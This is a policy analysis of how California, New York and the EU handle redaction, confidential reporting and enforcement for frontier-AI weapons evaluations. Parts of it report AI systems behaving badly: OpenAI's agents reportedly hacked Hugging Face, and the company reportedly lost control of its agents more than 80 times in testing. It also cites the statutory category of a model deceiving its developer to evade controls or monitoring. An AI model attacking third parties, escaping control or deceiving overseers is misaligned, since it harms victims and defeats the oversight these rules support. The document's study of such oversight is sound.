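Weapons evaluations raise privacy concerns because they involve people, such as the specialists who test a model or the volunteers in an uplift trial, but privacy is no longer a separate ground for redaction. A developer that wants to remove a specialist's name must show that a privacy law requires it or that publishing the name would endanger public safety. In practice, the developer will leave the name out of its summary.

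| | California | New York, current | New York, 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, other law | Same | Trade secrets, predictable risks to public safety, privacy, other law |
| Explanation | Required as far as the concern allows | Same | Not required |
| Retention of full text | Five years | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
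| Test results | Public summary | Public summary | Private records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

The 2025 text was weaker in some ways because it didn't require developers to explain redactions or publish a report on each model's results. But state officials could have asked for the safety protocol, the equivalent of today's framework, with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers would have known that officials could check their redactions. Lawmakers replaced this version before it took effect.

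### A question, a poor score and a fixed gap

If a test question's wording gives away part of a dangerous answer, the public safety ground for redaction clearly applies. But if removing two technical terms makes the question harmless, the rest should stay. The developer might then claim that the whole question is a trade secret, which would be plausible if it planned to reuse the test. On either ground, it could explain the redaction without doing harm. Neither state requires developers to publish a sample question, though, so a company that wants to avoid the issue will leave questions out.

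Withholding a poor score is harder to justify. Suppose a developer's published framework requires its safeguards to block at least 95% of dangerous requests in testing, but they block only 800 of 1,000. The developer could argue that revealing the figure would attract attackers to a poorly protected model. That argument has some merit, but a developer that believed it should probably delay the release until the safeguards worked, and it would then have a better score to publish.

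The developer might instead write in its summary that the safeguards "blocked most dangerous requests", which is literally true if they blocked 80%. But if it also claims to have met its framework's requirements, it has made a materially false statement, and if it deploys the model anyway, it has also violated the framework. The more precise a developer's public commitments are, the less it can hide in a summary. Without the framework's 95% target, "most" would be much harder to challenge.

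A developer may still have grounds to redact the method testers used to get around a safeguard, even if it fixed the problem before publishing its report. The fix weakens the case for secrecy, but the same method might work on other companies' models, and the public safety ground isn't limited to the developer's own models. A fair compromise would be to disclose the general kind of gap testers found, that the developer fixed it, and that a repeat test confirmed the fix. The developer could keep the method itself secret.

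If the gap is still open on the day of publication, the developer can confidently redact it. The clause applies at publication and doesn't require the developer to restore the passage once the danger has passed, so a gap fixed a month later can stay hidden in that document permanently. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed wider sharing after a fix, but neither state's clause includes anything similar.

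### Who can challenge a redaction

In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so researchers who suspect that a redaction is unnecessary can complain to that office but can't force a decision. They would also be guessing, because the best evidence is the redacted text itself.

Employees who have seen the full text are better placed to spot unnecessary redactions. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer violated the act. An unnecessary redaction would count as a violation. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover outside specialists a developer hires to test its model. New York's amending bill has no comparable provision.

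SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who shows the redacted text to an independent evaluator. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute the company's account. The case may make other employees more cautious about whom they talk to, although it wasn't about a redaction.

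If the Attorney General sued, the penalty would depend on what counts as a violation, which neither act defines. Ten unjustified redactions in one report could count as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in either state. If each redaction counted separately, the maximum would be $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. The New York figure would have been $280 million under the act's 2025 text. California's maximum was $10 million per violation until the last round of amendments.

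The penalty clauses also have a gap, because they omit the duty to retain the full text. They cover a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", which should include a developer whose published document has unnecessary or unexplained redactions. But a developer that destroyed the full text after a year would have violated the act and could still argue that no penalty applied. New York's 2025 text avoided this problem by attaching penalties to any violation of the section that contained its retention rule.

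That text also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which could have forced a developer to publish what it had wrongly withheld. The current acts provide only monetary penalties, although they preserve remedies under other laws. A company with billions in revenue might accept a $1 million penalty to keep a damaging result secret. Suing would also cost the state money. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, estimated that the state's Department of Justice might spend at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to enforce the act.

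California's Attorney General can at least demand documents. In late September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He is investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar subpoena could obtain the unredacted version of a risk report. But the case also shows the limits of SB 53, because the state concluded that the hack didn't meet the act's threshold for reporting incidents (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

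Nobody appears to have publicly challenged a redaction under SB 53, and New York's clause doesn't apply until January 2027. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework with a model named GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The company cited its safety report on the model, where it had written that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

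The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, considered the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing state law. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published the disputed passage. It would have had a note explaining the redaction if OpenAI had redacted the passage, and nothing to compare with the company's conduct if the passage had stayed in an internal manual.

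## What do officials in California and New York receive in confidence?

California officials receive two kinds of confidential report from AI developers, and New York officials will start receiving the same two kinds in January 2027. One summarizes the risks of using a model inside the company, and the other describes a serious incident. Neither is likely to include much from a weapons evaluation, so officials mostly have to rely on the same public summaries as everyone else.

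### Risks from internal use

Developers use new models themselves before releasing them, for example to write code or help design the next model. During that time a model could escape its developer's control, or an employee could misuse a version without safeguards. The California Legislature therefore required large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Section 1422 of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains New York's version of this requirement.

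The summaries are due every three months by default. In California a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing, so a company could try switching to annual reports without getting approval first. In New York the office has to agree to the change.

These summaries could give officials an early warning. If a company starts using a model internally in January and releases it in July, officials might read in April about a risk that the public can't learn of until the transparency report comes out.

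The confidential summaries are less useful for weapons risk, which comes mainly from people outside the company. When a developer tests a model on biology tasks to decide whether to release it, the test counts as an assessment of deployment risk, so the developer can leave the results out of the summary. It would have to include them if it had also assessed whether its own staff could misuse the model to build a weapon.

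Neither law prescribes what the internal-use summary must contain. The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to it, because the ban isn't limited to published documents. But only the Attorney General can enforce the ban, and it isn't clear that California's Office of Emergency Services may show him the summaries, because SB 53 expressly lets the office pass on incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention summaries. New York's office may share both kinds of report with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

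### What counts as an incident

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Each state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

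Both laws define four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

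A worrying weapons evaluation doesn't fit any of these. Suppose a developer finds in March that an unreleased model outperforms specialists at a dangerous task. It has no incident to report. In June it releases the model with filters and publishes a summary, which officials can read on the company's website. In August thieves copy the model's weights, which isn't an incident unless someone dies or is injured as a result. In September the company discovers that a user has got past the filters and seems to be planning an attack. This probably isn't an incident either, because nobody has been harmed yet.

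The emergency rule doesn't clearly cover the September case either. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. But an attack that someone is still planning isn't yet a critical safety incident. Most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

The high threshold has already excluded the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in that attack over about two and a half days in July 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. A threshold that excluded an attack of this scale would also exclude an alarming test score.

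### How the states protect the reports

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff access to internal-use reports | Only those with a "specific need to know" | Only those "authorized to know" |
| Precautions | "All necessary" | "All reasonable" |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when passing reports on | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them |
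| Annual reports on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

The limits on staff access apply only to reports about internal use. If an outsider used a model in a chemical attack, the developer's incident report could contain far more dangerous details than a routine summary, but neither law restricts which agency officials may read it.

The public records exemption in New York's bill, as introduced, refers to internal-use reports submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This seems to be a drafting error, and a court would probably overlook it. Both states' exemptions let officials refuse a public records request, but don't stop them from sharing a report with another part of government. If a report describes a biological attack, officials should probably share it quickly with federal agencies, which are more likely to employ people who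 can judge it. Federal records law would then apply to the federal copy.

The public will learn about incidents from annual reports containing "anonymized and aggregated" information. CalMatters pointed out that California's reports won't reveal which AI models were involved. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may also have trouble describing a single serious incident without identifying the company. California's report only has to cover incidents, so the public may never find out what the internal-use summaries contained, or even whether every company sent them. New York's office can add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this doesn't compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

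California could also stop receiving some incident reports. Its office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's. A developer could then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rule, even if that rule didn't require it to report anything to California. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

### Getting the full evaluation

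Neither law has a counterpart to the EU's Model Report. Developers don't have to send officials the unredacted version of a framework or the weapons evaluation behind a public summary, and neither law gives officials a specific right to request these documents. New York requires each large developer to name a contact person responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but doesn't state a duty to answer them.

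The attorneys general can use their general investigative powers instead. California's Government Code allows the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, to subpoena documents when investigating matters within their jurisdiction. New York's Executive Law allows its Attorney General to issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Neither power depends on the AI laws. The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it doesn't limit what the attorneys general can subpoena. A company could still object on other grounds, such as privilege or trade secrecy.

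OpenAI has already faced such demands from both states. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* describes a subpoena from a group of state attorneys general. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* discusses the document demands of New York's Attorney General, which included questions about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The investigation has little to do with weapons, but it suggests state lawyers are willing to ask how a developer tests and trains its models.

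California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after serving its September subpoena in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas only with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. A court hasn't ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal reasons for holding material back. But if the allegations are true, officials can't always get unredacted documents even with a subpoena.

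According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Most of these cases probably fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the state might never have heard of them without the investigation. The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

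A subpoena is even harder to use well for a weapons evaluation. The victim of the Hugging Face attack noticed it, but a misleading summary of a weapons test might give investigators no reason to look into it. If they do investigate, the company may have replaced the model by the time a court orders it to hand over the records.

### What New York gave up

New York's 2025 text would have given more information to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. They could have requested the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so a developer could have withheld trade secrets from the public but not from these officials. The New York State Senate version also required the protocol to describe the testing procedure in detail, so the officials could have checked how the developer planned to test for weapons risk.

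The developer's records of a weapons evaluation had to be detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, so they would presumably have included the questions, the grading rules and the methods testers used to draw out the model's full ability. Officials would have known that the records existed, but they might still have needed a subpoena to see them, because the text didn't give them automatic access. Under the current laws, a developer that keeps poor notes on its weapons tests probably violates nothing unless it promised better notes in its own framework.

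The 2025 definition of a safety incident was broader too. It included theft of a model's weights, unauthorized use of a model, and the critical failure of a technical control, even if nobody was hurt, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". In the example above, the developer would probably have had to report the August theft and the September plot within 72 hours. It still wouldn't have had to report the March test result.

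The current law is better in other ways. Unlike the 2025 text, it requires summaries of internal-use risk, limits which staff can read sensitive documents, and exempts those documents from public records requests. Under the 2025 text, officials who held a nearly complete safety protocol would have had to rely on the general exceptions in New York's records law to keep it confidential.

### What the new office could restore

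New York's office could restore part of this by rule, because section 1429 lets it add reporting and publication requirements. The section lists "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as one example. Anyone can already download the published version, so such a rule would be useful mainly if it required the unredacted one.

The examples don't include weapons evaluations, but the list isn't exhaustive. The office could probably require large developers to submit the full assessment behind each public summary, or at least the scores, the human baselines and an account of the testers' effort. It also seems able to ask for reports of stolen weights or foiled plots without calling them critical safety incidents.

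It is less clear that the office could restore the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. Section 1429 mentions reporting and publication but not record-keeping, so the office would have to argue that it needs the records to implement the rest of the act. Developers would reply that lawmakers had considered this duty and repealed it.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem for any of these rules. The law's public records exemption covers only incident reports and internal-use assessments, and a New York agency can't create a new exemption by rule. If the office collected full weapons evaluations, it would have to rely on the general exceptions to keep them confidential, such as those for trade secrets and for information that could endanger someone's life or safety. Those exceptions would probably cover the most dangerous passages, but developers could reasonably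 object to handing over the documents. The office could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company without taking a copy, or lawmakers could extend the exemption.

### Employees who come forward

In California, an employee can tell the Attorney General about a weapons evaluation without waiting for a subpoena. SB 53 protects staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. That protection should cover the people who run weapons evaluations, because harm from a weapon built with a model's help can be such an incident.

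These employees may report violations of the act and activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. The second ground is especially important for weapons tests because a company could comply with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model. An employee who had seen a frightening result and thought the safeguards inadequate could go to the Attorney General without having to argue that the company had broken any law.

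A developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected disclosure. If it punishes an employee for making one, the employee has to show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process for raising concerns, give monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and report to their officers and directors every quarter.

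The protection for employees has gaps. The act's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the confidential reports. An employee who reported to it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, but the "need to know" limit doesn't apply to them unless they concern internal use. An employee who wants to report concerns about a weapons test would be wise to describe the result first and leave out the most dangerous details until there is a secure way to share them.

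New York's amending bill contains no similar protection, so its officials can't count on hearing from the people who ran the tests.

### California's first year

Little is known about how well California's channel has worked since January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, accepts both kinds of report through a secure online portal. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what people can submit but doesn't give the number of reports received or staff who read them. The first annual report should give some idea of how many incidents the office has reviewed.

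The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is well suited to protecting sensitive files and assessing a hack. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires different expertise. Cal OES has at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen, who moved there from Oxford and coauthored the SB 53 implementation report with Ziosi. That report describes the act's approach as "trust but verify", with companies managing their own risks and government bodies checking their claims. For weapons evaluations, the act relies much more on trust than on verification, because the officials who receive the confidential reports don't get the evidence they would need to check a public summary.

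New York's office will receive money from developers, and its staff will work alongside people who are used to handling companies' confidential information, because the department also supervises banks and insurers. The office will still have to hire or borrow people who understand weapons evaluations, and it will compete with developers for them.

Pressure to strengthen California's law has grown since the Hugging Face attack. Even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom told Cal OES and another agency to recommend ways to verify companies' frameworks independently and to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting proposals include broader incident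 reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

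Letting independent testers examine weapons risk directly would be a major improvement. But a longer list of loss-of-control incidents wouldn't include a model that answers a user's questions about weapons, because nobody has lost control of it. If legislators want state officials to learn before an attack that a model does this, they will have to require developers to report dangerous test results or submit the evaluations themselves.

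## How does the European Union separate what its regulator sees from what the public sees?

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to give the regulator much more information than either state law does, but to publish less. They must give the AI Office their complete frameworks and examples of what their models wrote in weapons evaluations. They only have to publish summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

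### One model's timetable

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, signs the Code and plans to launch Heron in the EU on Monday 5 October 2026. The timetable comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter sets out its requirements as numbered "measures".

The developer must approve its Safety and Security Framework by 21 September, at least two weeks before launch. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to it. The framework describes the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and its estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Officials see that estimate, which many companies would rather keep from competitors.

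The Model Report is due by launch day, and Measure 7.7 allows only the redactions that national security laws require. A developer can take up to 15 more business days, which for Heron would be until 26 October, if it sends an interim report at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to justify the decision to launch but doesn't have to include the full test results. People could therefore be using Heron for three weeks while officials had the argument for its safety but little of the supporting evidence.

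After launch, the developer must update the report at least every six months while Heron is among its most capable models, unless Heron hasn't changed or another exception applies. It must also update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

These rules would require developers to report more than the state laws do. If thieves copied a model's weights, as in the earlier example, the developer would have five days to report the theft, even if nobody was hurt. The suspected plot in that example would probably count as a "near miss", which the Code lists among its example reasons to update a Model Report. But under the Code, as under the state laws, an alarming test result could go unreported. The Model Report isn't due until launch, so officials might not learn about a dangerous model that a company was using only internally.

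### What the Model Report contains on weapons

The Code defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by making weapons significantly easier to develop or more harmful. The definition has no minimum number of casualties, so a developer couldn't ignore a chemical attack because it would injure only 40 people.

Measure 7.3 then requires the report to include:

- the results of the developer's risk modelling, which traces how the model could lead to harm
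- all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the risk
- a description of the tasks, the scoring, and the methods used to draw out the model's full ability
- comparisons with human baselines, where they apply, and between versions of the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a description of every safeguard and its limitations, and of the measures that protect the model's weights

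For Heron, this is close to the full record in the earlier table, including how the testers raised its score. The developer couldn't run five weapons tests and report only the three with reassuring results.

The samples have to be random, so the developer can't choose harmless ones. Heron answered 78 of the 120 questions correctly, so five random samples have a 99.5% chance of including at least one correct answer. Random samples are less useful for finding flaws in the test. In the example, 40 of the questions had little to do with weapons. Five samples would have an 87% chance of including at least one of those, which might make an official suspicious but wouldn't show that such questions made up a third of the test.

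Heron's safeguards let through 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and there is an 86% chance that five samples would include none of those 30. The AI Office can ask for more, and 75 samples would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. It might not need to ask, because the developer must also hand over any records of the model's behavior that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk, and requests that got past the safeguards should qualify.

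These requirements make the report useful to officials but dangerous if it leaks. It combines several kinds of detail that the Frontier Model Forum would restrict to trusted networks or a smaller group. A thief could learn how to get better answers out of Heron, which requests its filters miss, and how the company guards its weights. The AI Office also receives reports from competing developers, so someone who broke into its files could compare models and pick the one with the weakest safeguards.

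The AI Office can also ask for detailed descriptions of a developer's evaluations and safeguards, which Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep for at least ten years after launch. The state laws require developers to keep redacted text for five years. Smaller companies may put less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size makes this necessary, although their models could be just as dangerous.

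### A "sufficiently secure channel"

A developer can give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link or through "a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office". The Code doesn't define "sufficiently", so the AI Office decides which channels are secure enough.

Developers must submit frameworks, Model Reports and reports of serious incidents through an online platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says the platform ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what developers share, meaning that outsiders can't read a file, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and officials can tell who sent it.

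Those properties mainly protect a document on its way to Brussels. Once it arrives, the risk depends on how many people can open it and what kind of computer they use. Ordinary precautions are probably enough for most of a Model Report. The exception is a handful of correct answers to weapons questions, which officials could more safely read at the developer's office, leaving without a copy. The Code might allow this, because Measure 7.7 requires the developer to provide "access" to the report, but the Commission tells developers to submit documents through EU SEND, which leaves little room for it.

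The rules are similarly rigid once the Commission is considering a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires companies to send documents digitally. They can use registered mail or hand delivery only if digital transmission is impossible or extremely difficult, so a company can't choose a courier merely because a document is too dangerous to send digitally.

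### What the developer has to publish

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and of the safeguards and security measures. The signatory leaves out material that would undermine those measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

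The Code doesn't list public safety as a reason for leaving something out, although both state laws include it among their five grounds for redaction. Often this makes no difference. The developer could still withhold the 30 requests that got past Heron's safeguards, because publishing them would clearly help people defeat those safeguards. But suppose the developer wants to withhold one of Heron's correct answers, or an analysis of which step in building a weapon novices find hardest. Publishing either one wouldn't weaken a filter or expose the weights, and it wouldn't necessarily help a competitor. A lawyer could argue that secrecy is itself a safety mitigation, but the argument is weak, because the Code's examples are mostly technical measures such as filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse, and limiting who can use it.

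The words "if and insofar as necessary" mostly fill the gap. They limit how much a developer must publish, as well as whether it must publish at all. Publishing a correct answer to a weapons question would increase the risk, so it can't be necessary to mitigate that risk. Outside scientists might need the answer to assess the risk, which is the other purpose that Measure 10.2 mentions. But under the Code, every measure must be interpreted in light of the overall objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Making a developer publish something that makes a weapon easier to obtain would defeat that objective. The summary needs only high-level descriptions, so a developer can meet the minimum without including such details.

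A developer could use the same wording to justify publishing nothing. The Code requires a public summary only if publication is "necessary", whereas California and New York apply that word to redactions, so a developer there needs a reason to withhold something. Under the Code, a developer could argue that a public summary is unnecessary because the AI Office has the whole Model Report and can assess the risk by itself. The Code doesn't require the developer to explain this decision to the public, or to mark what it removed from any summary it publishes.

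That argument would exempt every signatory with such a model, because they all give the AI Office a Model Report, and Measure 10.2 would then never require anyone to publish one. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and applies the principle of EU law that a provision should have some practical effect. The same approach works for Measure 10.2, which expressly exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. That exemption would be pointless if developers didn't normally have to publish. The Code's glossary also classes the commitment to transparency as a form of risk mitigation.

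The better reading is that a developer normally has to publish a summary for a new frontier model, and that the necessity condition limits the detail. Even so, the public may learn little from it. Heron's developer could write that the model "shows substantial knowledge of laboratory troubleshooting" and that its filters "block most dangerous requests", without giving its score or the specialists'. The largest American companies have to publish a transparency report in California anyway, so the weakness of the EU requirement matters more for a model that meets the EU's lower computing threshold but isn't a frontier model in either state.

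### Who else can read a Model Report

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets, investigations and "public and national security interests". Officials can therefore keep information secret on security grounds, which Measure 10.2 leaves out. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Code confirms that Article 78 applies to the information signatories send.

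People outside the AI Office's staff can sometimes read a confidential report. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can ask for information the office has received if this is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, according to Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. The Commission can also hire outside experts to evaluate a model. The office will probably need these experts, because few people understand both AI and biological weapons. They have to commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if they have an agreement that protects it adequately.

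A competitor's lawyers can sometimes read a company's Model Report too. Suppose the Commission proposes to fine Heron's developer for careless testing, and its file includes a rival's Model Report as an example of careful testing. Under the July regulation, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the file without redactions, but its employees can't. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm to the company that submitted it outweighs the other company's need to see it. That test suits business secrets better than weapons information, because a leaked weapons detail would mainly endanger the public rather than the company that submitted it. Officials could still reduce the danger by making the lawyers read the report on the Commission's premises.

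### What happens if a researcher asks for the report

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can request documents that the Commission holds, including ones it received from companies. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of the public's interest in knowing. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

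A researcher who asked for Heron's Model Report would have almost no chance of getting the sample answers, because courts rarely question a refusal on public security grounds. In *Sison v Council* (2007), a man the EU had put on a terrorism list asked for the documents behind that decision, and the Court of Justice held that the Council had wide discretion to refuse.

A request for the scores is more likely to succeed. Nobody could build a weapon from knowing that Heron got 65% and specialists got 60%, so the Commission would probably have to cite commercial interests to refuse. A drug company made a similar argument in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), claiming that a clinical study report it had submitted to the EU's medicines regulator should be presumed confidential as a whole. The court disagreed and expected companies to show how releasing specific passages would harm them. An AI developer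 would reply that Article 78 gives its report stronger protection, and the courts do accept a general presumption of confidentiality for some investigation files. No court seems to have decided whether such a presumption covers a Model Report.

Oddly, the EU relies on its ordinary access rules even though it has more to protect than the states, whose laws exempt their much less revealing reports from public records requests altogether.

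### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter, which covers weapons risk, matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the total is a little misleading on that subject. Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

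A developer that hasn't signed the Code must report its own compliance measures to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's. These developers may get more requests for information and model access, because officials know less about what they are doing. The Act also requires them to document their evaluations and the results, and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request.

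But they don't have to send five random samples from each evaluation, and the Act doesn't require them to publish a summary of their weapons results. Any requirement for Meta to publish such a summary would come from California's law.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

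Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She didn't name the companies, and said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She didn't mention weapons evaluations, although companies that answered honestly about outside evaluators would reveal something about how well they test for weapons risk.

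There appears to be no public count of the Model Reports that the AI Office has received. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every signatory has sent the reports it owes, how often the office has agreed to a delay, or whether anyone has cited a national security law to redact one.

It is also unclear whether the office has enough staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to read long technical reports on chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, many of which need updating twice a year. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler notes, and opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use it to tell the office that a Model Report left out a bad result.

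Officials can check a Model Report for themselves. When the Commission evaluates a model, the July regulation lets it demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the weights. It can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask. If officials doubted that Heron scored 65%, they could run the test again. If they found an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious damage, they could keep Heron off the market while they investigated. In September, a spokesman stressed that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). California's and New York's AI laws give officials no comparable powers.

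The table compares what a large developer has to disclose in each place, and to whom.

| | EU, if the developer signed the Code | California | New York, from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of the framework withheld from the public | AI Office | Attorney General, if he obtains them by subpoena or lawsuit | Same, unless the new office requires them |
| Full weapons results | AI Office | Attorney General, on the same condition | Same, unless the new office requires them |
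| Summary of results | Public, where necessary | Public | Public |
| Explanation of what is missing | Not required | Public, as far as the concern allows | Same |
| Risks from internal use | No separate report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Serious incidents | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |

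## When does other law forbid publishing or sharing the findings?

Federal law can prevent a US developer from disclosing a finding about its own model, even to a regulator in confidence. The strictest rules cover nuclear weapons information. Federal law usually doesn't restrict disclosure of findings about chemical and biological weapons, unless a federal agency took part in the test or the developer wants to send technical details abroad.

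### Nuclear secrets that a company produces itself

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secret information called Restricted Data. The category covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information, so lawyers often describe Restricted Data as "born secret".

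As a safeguard for private citizens and companies, the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allow only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately produced information, and require them to do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, but it doesn't have to give details.

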